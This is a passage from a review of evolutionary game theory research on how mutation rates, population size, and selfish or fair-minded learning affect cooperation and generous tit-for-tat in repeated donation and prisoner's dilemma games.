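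Nowak also changed how mutants arise. In the main donation-game simulations, players respond to both players' last moves, so a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating. In a new mutant, each probability is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.9999 or a random value in between, so about one mutant in 81 is almost exactly TFT. If all values were equally likely, only one in 160,000 would have all four probabilities within 0.05 of TFT's. Cooperation was much less successful when Nowak removed this bias, so the result depends partly on which mutants tend to arise.

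The main test was a donation game with c at 0.95 times b. This is a very hard case for reciprocity. The ceiling on GTFT's forgiveness is only 5 per cent, and WSLS can't resist defectors at all because it needs b to exceed 2c. Nowak counts a population as cooperative from the time its cooperation rate rises above 90 per cent until it falls below 70 per cent. With 1,000 players and strong selection (β = 100), the results were:

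| Mutation rate | Typical state of the population |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Defective more often than cooperative |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | Cooperative nearly all the time |
| Above 0.05 | Between the two nearly all the time |

Populations of 100 players also had a best mutation rate, about 0.014, but the peak in cooperation was lower and narrower. With c almost unchanged, the median cooperation rate among players with two rounds of memory rose from 54 per cent with 100 players to 97 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 10,000. When c was 0.99 times b, players with one round of memory failed to cooperate in populations below about 2,500, but reached about 91 per cent cooperation with 100,000.

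Nowak explains this by arguing that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift into leniency. Mutation can slow the drift towards ALLC in a large population by sustaining a varied community of strategies, but in a small population it only shortens the cooperative periods.

The lengths of these periods suggest that slower drift is only part of the explanation. With 1,000 players, β = 10 and very rare mutation, cooperative periods last about 20,000 generations and defective ones about 80,000, so the population cooperates roughly a fifth of the time. A mutation rate of 0.0003 lengthens cooperative periods to about 50,000 generations, which alone would raise the cooperative share to just under 40 per cent. A rate of 0.005 shortens defective periods to a few hundred generations, which alone would raise the share to about 98 per cent.

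Most of the gain therefore comes from escaping defection quickly, because frequent mutation supplies the strict reciprocators that can invade defectors. Mutation also shortens periods of defection in small populations, but with this much mutation they lose cooperation almost as quickly as they gain it, while large populations keep it longer.

The result also requires moderate selection and few mistakes. Under extremely strong selection (β = 10,000), a population of 100 was cooperative at most 15 per cent of the time, and larger ones cooperated only within a narrow range of mutation rates. The extreme probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9999 mean an error rate of one in 10,000. When Nowak raised this rate to around 1 per cent, cooperation fell in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas. This is to be expected if players can forgive only rarely. Two GTFT players with q = 0.03 cooperate in 99.7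 per cent of rounds at the lower error rate but in only about 80 per cent at the higher one, because each mistake starts a long run of retaliation.

### When mutation leads to defection

*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) seems to contradict these findings. Its simulations had 1,024 players on a grid. At every step, each player played one round with each of its eight neighbours, then 1 per cent of the players died and the offspring of others replaced them. In one version the parents were neighbours of the dead player, and in the other they could come from anywhere on the grid.

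Each player had five genes, one for the probability of cooperating in the first round and four for the responses to both players' last moves. When a player reproduced, each gene had a small chance of mutating to a random value. With Axelrod's payoffs, players evolved to cooperate at low mutation rates and to defect at high ones. The switch happened at about 2.5 per cent per gene when parents were neighbours and about 1.5 per cent when they could come from anywhere.

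Iliopoulos and colleagues explain the switch by how well players can predict their opponents. Cooperating is risky unless the opponent is likely to cooperate in return. Frequent mutation makes that less certain, because even close relatives may play differently. Replacing more players at each step had a similar effect because it shortened the games. Players who remembered two rounds could sustain cooperation at a higher total mutation rate across all their genes, as expected if this explanation is right.

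The studies contradict each other much less when their mutation rates are all expressed as the share of newborn players with at least one altered gene. A rate of 1.5 per cent per gene gives a share of about 7 per cent. Nowak's populations also stop cooperating reliably above 5 per cent, and those of Tkadlec and colleagues at around 10 per cent. Iliopoulos and colleagues found cooperation at 0.5 per cent per gene, which gives a share of about 2.5 per cent, within Nowak's cooperative range and far from the rare-mutation limit. The three studies therefore agree that heavy mutation destroys cooperation. Iliopoulos and colleagues focused on this upper limit, while the other two studies also examined what happens when mutation is too rare.

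A rough calculation shows why cooperation fails above a certain mutation rate. Suppose b = 1, c = 0.95 and the residents play GTFT with q = 0.02. Residents earn 0.05 from each other, and a defector earns 0.02 from them. But a random mutant cooperates with a defector half the time on average, so the defector earns 0.5 from it. Once random mutants make up about 6 per cent of the population, defectors earn more than residents. This is close to the mutation rate at which cooperation fails in Nowak's simulations.

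The same calculation with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3 gives a limit of around 60 per cent, so it can't explain why the players of Iliopoulos and colleagues turn to defection so early. Axelrod's payoffs are also fairly favourable to cooperation. Weak selection is a plausible reason for the early defection. In their model, a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to its accumulated score, so a mutation that lowers the score by 10 per cent reduces the number of offspring by only about 10 per cent and can survive for around ten generations. If 7 per cent of newborns have an altered gene, most of the population could be carrying a recent, harmful mutation. Running Nowak's simulation with this form of reproduction and gene-by-gene mutation would test this explanation.

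### A mutation threshold on a grid

Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, found a threshold in the other direction, with cooperation spreading only when mutation was frequent enough. Their 16,384 players, arranged on a grid, always cooperated, always defected or played TFT. Each played 2,000 rounds with every neighbour, then copied the strategy and error rate of the most successful player nearby. When the typical starting error rate was one in 10,000, TFT took over the whole grid at mutation rates between about 1 and 80 per cent, and cooperation broke down at higher rates.

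However, mutation in this model changes only players' error rates, not their strategies. TFT players who make fewer mistakes have fewer feuds and earn more, so others copy both their strategy and their accuracy. The threshold therefore suggests that evolving greater accuracy can be an alternative to forgiveness, because it leaves reciprocators with fewer mistakes to forgive. It isn't evidence that a variety of strategies protects cooperation. TFT also stopped taking over when Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau drew each player's opponents from the whole grid, so the result doesn't carry over to the well-mixed populations in which Nowak found cooperation.

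### Whether the lasting cooperators are generous

Population size and mutation rate can clearly reverse the outcome, but higher cooperation doesn't by itself show that generous players are responsible. The most direct evidence for their role comes from Tkadlec and colleagues, who recorded how often players used each reactive strategy. With a hundred players and c at half of b, strategies near ALLD were the most common at a mutation rate of 0.01 per cent. At 1 per cent, versions of GTFT with forgiveness below the ceiling were the most common. But reactive players have few ways to sustain cooperation other than GTFT.

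Nowak's players have more options because they can also consider their own last move. When c is 0.95 times b, they could use GTFT with a q below 5 per cent, or the cautious variant of WSLS that Baek and colleagues studied, which could return to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of at most about 5 per cent. Both strategies keep defectors out, but the WSLS variant also resists unconditional cooperators, which would make it less vulnerable to drift. Nowak reports how much the populations in the donation game cooperate and for how long, but not which of these strategies they use.

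Some indirect evidence suggests that random forgiveness matters. Players with one round of memory no longer reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when Nowak restricted their cooperation probabilities to almost 0 or almost 1. This restriction excludes both GTFT and the cautious relative of WSLS, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Players with two rounds of memory did well even under the restriction, so they can do without random forgiveness.

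The cooperators that evolved in the simulations of Iliopoulos and colleagues were not typical GTFT players. At a low mutation rate, with neighbours as parents, the average strategy had these probabilities of cooperating:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.99 |
| Player cooperated, opponent defected | 0.23 |
| Player defected, opponent cooperated | 0.32 |
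| Both defected | 0.45 |

When it cooperates and the other player defects, this strategy forgives the defection nearly a quarter of the time, as a moderately generous player would. But after defecting against a cooperator, it defects again about two thirds of the time, whereas a GTFT player would return to cooperation. The figures are averages over 80 runs, so they may combine several strategies.

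One could test what sustains cooperation in the large populations by recording the strategies present during Nowak's cooperative periods, then repeating the runs while blocking every mutant close to GTFT. If cooperation became much rarer or shorter, generous players would be essential. If it hardly changed, other reciprocators could sustain it without them. A further run could let mutants play but prevent anyone from copying them, as in the test of non-hereditary variation by Tkadlec and colleagues. If a population that started with only GTFT players then cooperated for just as long, a steady supply of unusual opponents would be enough to keep GTFT from becoming too lenient. If cooperation ended sooner, the longer periods would depend on a lasting mix of strategies.

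## Whether agents copy successful others or adjust their own rules

In most of the simulations so far, strategies spread because players copy more successful players or because successful players have more offspring. Players can instead adjust their own strategy a little at a time, in whatever direction raises their payoff. Players who do this don't need to know what anyone else earns, and an adjustment may make them less like the most successful player.

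Suppose 40 per cent of a population plays GTFT with q = 1/2 and the rest plays ALLD, with b = 3, c = 1 and hardly any mistakes. Defectors earn 0.6 per round and GTFT players 0.5, so under imitation defection spreads and eliminates the GTFT players. If everyone instead adjusts their own rule, GTFT players gain by forgiving less, because the defections they see come from ALLD players, who never respond. Defectors gain by returning cooperation more often, because only GTFT players cooperate with them, and those players do respond. Both groups therefore start to move towards TFT, and the GTFT players remain reciprocators.

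### How selfish learners move

Wolfe and Plotkin study learners who use gradient ascent, which means that they change p and q in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. The payoff formula for reactive strategies gives the effect of a small increase in either probability against one opponent:

effect of raising p = (br₂ − c)/(1 − r₁r₂) × share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates

effect of raising q = (br₂ − c)/(1 − r₁r₂) × share of rounds in which the opponent defects

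Each effect depends on how often the player uses that probability. As before, cooperating more increases a player's payoff only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity r₂ is above c/b. Each learner averages the effects over the population and multiplies these averages by a learning rate to get the size of the next step.

Players surrounded by defectors therefore lose their forgiveness much faster than their willingness to return cooperation. If defectors cooperate only by mistake, in one round out of a thousand, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A player who starts at (0.9, 0.5) ends up very close to (0.9, 0), which is nearly TFT.

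### One learning rate or many

Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation has 2,500 players, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each player starts with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. In every learning step, they all play one another and then adjust their strategies at the same time. In one version, everyone has a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, each player has a fixed rate drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average is the same.

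With a shared rate, the population ends up always defecting (ALLD) and earns almost nothing. With varied rates, it approaches generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q close to its ceiling, 1 − c/b, which is one half here. Two such players each earn 0.499 per round, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Both populations become less cooperative at first. Among random strategies, r is negative as often as it is positive and averages zero, so cooperating more brings too little in return. Every player lowers both p and q, and p initially falls by between half and twice as much as q. Players who learn quickly soon defect almost unconditionally.

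Slow learners have hardly changed by then. When they lose their forgiveness, most of their opponents are already defectors, so their p stays high. In a population of only defectors, a player with q = 1/2 takes 5 steps to stop forgiving at a learning rate of 0.2 and 100 steps at 0.01. If all players learn at the same rate, they go through the early phase together, and those who would have become strict reciprocators also lose much of their p.

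In both versions, the population reaches a point where nobody forgives. The players who share a learning rate then have a higher average p, but those with varied rates include some with a much higher p. These few matter more than the average. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for this stage shows how many defectors a single reciprocator can offset in the eyes of another player with the same p:

| p of both players | Defectors that one such opponent offsets |
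|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 41 |
| 0.99 | About 4,000 |

Two strict reciprocators copy each other's moves for a long time, so each additional act of cooperation between them brings a large return. A handful of them can therefore keep one another reciprocating in a population of mostly defectors. If everyone else defects, TFT players have to make up about a third of the population to make a pure defector start returning cooperation.

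Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether the distribution of p at this stage decides the outcome by switching the players' learning rates at that point. Players who had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they all continued at the same low rate. Players who had shared a rate still ended up always defecting when they continued at varied rates.

Forgiveness returns only after reciprocity has built up. In the simulation with varied rates, some strict reciprocators were already becoming more forgiving before the first defectors began to cooperate. By step 5,800, every player almost always returned cooperation, and forgiveness (q) averaged 0.41. As average q approached one half, a few very forgiving players began to exploit the others by returning cooperation less often. Most of the population responded by forgiving slightly less, and nearly all the exploiters went back to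 returning cooperation.

One exploiter remained when the simulation ended after 25,000 steps. Wolfe and Plotkin then took a sample of 125 players, including the exploiter, multiplied their learning rates by 100, and continued the simulation. After ten billion more steps, all 125 were very close to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT).

### What is proved and what is simulated

Wolfe and Plotkin prove several results about the later stages, but the role of slow learners rests on simulation:

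| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If nobody forgives and p is low enough across the population, everyone ends at ALLD | Proof |
| If nobody forgives and p is high enough across the population, everyone ends at TFT | Proof, but only if q cannot change |
| Among players who always return cooperation, apart from mistakes, learning stops only at GTFT with q at the ceiling | Proof |
| If identical players share a small enough learning rate and become slightly too forgiving, they never return to GTFT | Proof |
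| Slow learners preserve enough reciprocity for the population to reach GTFT | Simulation |
| Populations with varied rates recover from small disturbances | Simulation, in all 500 runs |

The condition in the second row holds when the population average of (br − c)(1 + r) is positive. Neither simulated population met a condition for ALLD or TFT when it first stopped forgiving. The population with a shared rate met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900. The population with varied rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for TFT, so no proof covers its path to GTFT.

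GTFT is fragile at its maximum level of forgiveness, where r is exactly c/b, because raising everyone's q by even one part in a million pushes r below c/b. With a shared learning rate of 0.2, all the players then lower p and q together, and in the simulation they ended up unforgiving and heading toward ALLD. With varied rates, slow learners again kept a high p, and the population returned to GTFT after some oscillation.

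Wolfe and Plotkin also varied the payoffs, the population size and the spread of learning rates. A wider spread of learning rates allowed cooperation at lower benefits, but at some benefit levels no spread was wide enough. Chance often decided the outcome with ten players, but with a thousand, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined it.

When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every step, a population reached GTFT-like strategies even though its members all shared one learning rate rather than having varied rates. In isolated pairs with random changes, however, cooperation still fell below 5 per cent in 98.9 per cent of 1,000 pairs.

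### Learning from one partner or from many

Isolated pairs also do badly under a simpler form of selfish learning. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) paired learners whose chance of cooperating depends on both players' last moves. Each learner tries a small random change to one of these probabilities and keeps it if it raises their own payoff against the current partner. With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6 per cent of 100,000 pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

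The result changed when one of the two learners tried to raise the pair's total payoff if both earned about the same, and to reduce the gap if they didn't. If both start as defectors, their payoffs are equal but low, so this learner begins to cooperate occasionally. Once the partner exploits this, the learner makes its cooperation depend on what the partner does. Cooperating then becomes profitable for the selfish partner too, and most pairs end up cooperating.

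McAvoy and colleagues then let selfish and fair-minded learning compete under replicator dynamics. Selfish learning won if players compared the two methods' payoffs after fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies. If they compared payoffs after about 60 opportunities, fair-minded learning won regardless of its starting share of the population.

People don't seem to learn purely selfishly either. McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was a program. One program was a close relative of GTFT: it always returned cooperation and forgave 18 or 36 per cent of defections, depending on its own last move. Another was extortionate. Both rewarded additional cooperation equally, so selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both.

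Against the generous program, cooperation rose from 31 per cent in the first three rounds to 85 per cent in the last three. Against the extortionate one, it started at the same level but ended at 33 per cent. The programs also differed in their opening move, but the difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. This suggests that people in the original version were reacting to unfairness. A forgiving player may therefore get more cooperation from people than the payoffs alone predict.

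Selfish learners can do much better if they keep changing partners. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 gradient learners who played with Axelrod's payoffs and adjusted their strategies after every game. In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell close to 1, the payoff from mutual defection. When players met a random partner each time, it also fell at first, but then rose to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. When players could use only reactive strategies, the population went through the same stages as Wolfe and Plotkin's. Most players moved towards ALLD, those near TFT drew them back to cooperation, and limited forgiveness developed last.

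All of these learners had the same learning rate, so variation in rates isn't always necessary. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the success to brief encounters with random partners. But McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found the same success in an infinite population, using an equation that adjusts players according to the average effect of all possible partners, so chance encounters can't fully explain it.

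The payoffs may also matter. In Axelrod's game, a player who cooperates loses 1 or 2 points and gives the other player 3 or 4, which is somewhat more favourable than giving up half of what the other player gains. Wolfe and Plotkin found that populations need less variation in learning rates as the benefit grows. Running their model with a shared rate and Axelrod's payoffs would show how much of the difference the payoffs explain.

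### Copying others on the basis of a few payoffs

In most models of imitation, players compare average payoffs over all their games, even though they often remember only one round when choosing a move. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) examined what happens if players compare only what each earned in the last round.

Comparing only the last payoffs lowers the limit on how forgiving GTFT players can be before defection spreads. Suppose a lone defector enters a large population of GTFT players and the games are very long. A GTFT player's last payoff is almost always b − c. The defector's is b if the opponent has just forgiven, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. If players nearly always copy whoever earned more, the defector gains imitators when q is above one half. The limit on q is therefore one half whatever the benefit,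 compared with 1 − c/b when players compare average payoffs. With b = 10 and c = 1, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 reactive players with rare mutations. These are the average cooperation rates:

| What players compare | b = 3, c = 1 | b = 10, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs over all games | 52% | 98% |
| Payoffs from the last round only | 37% | 51% |

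The players who compared only their last payoffs were also less generous and found it harder to escape from defection. At the higher benefit, it took an average of 798 mutants before one replaced ALLD, versus 159 when players compared average payoffs.

Remembering one more payoff restores most of the lost cooperation. If b is more than 2c, a defector comes out ahead only if the opponent forgives twice, which happens with probability q². The ceiling on q therefore rises to about 0.71, and cooperation rates in the simulations were close to those with full information. Using average payoffs is a reasonable simplification when players remember at least two payoffs, but players who remember only one are easily misled by a lucky defector.

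### Whether forgiveness should come late

Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations suggest that early forgiveness harms cooperation and late forgiveness secures it. The claim about early forgiveness has good support. A player with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 has a degree of reciprocity (r = p − q) of only 0.3, which is too low to give others a reason to cooperate when c is half of b. If the same player stops forgiving (q = 0), r rises to 0.9 and cooperating with them becomes profitable.

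Players move towards TFT when the average of (br − c)(1 + r) is positive. Suppose nobody forgives at the start, every value of p is equally likely, and b = 1 and c = 1/2. The average is then about 1/12, so everyone moves towards TFT, whatever their learning rates. If forgiveness (q) is also random at the start, players who all learn at a rate of 0.2 end in defection. The two populations differ only in their initial forgiveness, although the proof for the unforgiving one assumes that q stays at its minimum.

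Imitation models with pairs of players give mostly similar results for this early stage. In the 1992 experiment, GTFT took over only after near-TFT players had displaced the defectors, and in the simulations of Glynatsi and colleagues, strategies close to TFT were the most likely to replace ALLD. But imitation can also eliminate the strict players before they are needed. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014) found in *Reactive Strategies* that GTFT wins under replicator dynamics only if the number of available strategies is not too large; otherwise, defection wins. The result also depended on which version of the dynamics they used.

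Late forgiveness raises payoffs because it ends the feuds between TFT players, but learners who become more forgiving also lower their r until it only just deters defection. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, variation in learning rates lets cooperation recover from a disturbance, while forgiveness alone does not.

In imitation models, cooperation often ends when players become too forgiving late in a run, because defectors exploit them and others copy the defectors. Agents that learn by adjusting their own rules become less forgiving when exploited, which makes exploitation unprofitable again.

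The size of the changes in strategy also matters. If new strategies are always tiny variations on the existing one, imitation can produce nearly the same dynamics as learning. A population in which everyone plays the same strategy then moves in the direction that raises payoffs, as identical learners do, and a population of defectors can never escape defection.

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) extended this analysis to players who respond to both players' last moves in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. Even when a donor gave up only a tenth of what the recipient gained, adaptation lowered all four probabilities of cooperating at half of the 6,561 strategies they checked, and raised all four at only 22 per cent. Learners escape this decline only if the population still contains some strict reciprocators. Slow learners can preserve them, and in imitation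 models frequent mutation can supply them.

### What the learning models leave out

Gradient learners need to know how a slight change in p or q would affect their payoff against everyone else, which is hard to work out from a series of moves alone. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin relaxed this requirement by letting players try small random changes against their current partner and keep those that helped, and the population still did very well. Wolfe and Plotkin haven't tested learners who estimate the effects from a sample of opponents. They also consider only reactive strategies, so their results don't show whether WSLS or extortionate strategies would change the outcome.

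It is also unclear whether slow learners would survive if learning rates could evolve. While cooperation is collapsing, slow learners keep cooperating with defectors, so they earn less than fast learners. The reciprocity that slow learners preserve benefits everyone later, including the fast learners. But if players copied one another's learning rates during the collapse, slow learners could disappear before the population recovered.

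Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, found a similar result for a related trait, how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the more responsive of two learners defected more often and earned more. When responsiveness could evolve, it often increased without limit, but in some other games it settled at a moderate level. The finding doesn't transfer directly to repeated games, where a player who always defects can lose the benefits of later cooperation. Responsiveness also differs from a learning rate because it affects how reliably players choose better strategies rather than how far they move in each step.

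The learning models also have no newcomers. Players start with a wide range of strategies and then only adjust them. If everyone started as a defector, no learner would gain by cooperating slightly more, and defection would be permanent. A steady flow of newcomers with random strategies could supply reciprocators, but it could also keep disturbing a population that has settled at GTFT. Adding newcomers at different rates to Wolfe and Plotkin's simulation would show whether cooperation still lasts longer among learners than among imitators when newcomers can disrupt it.
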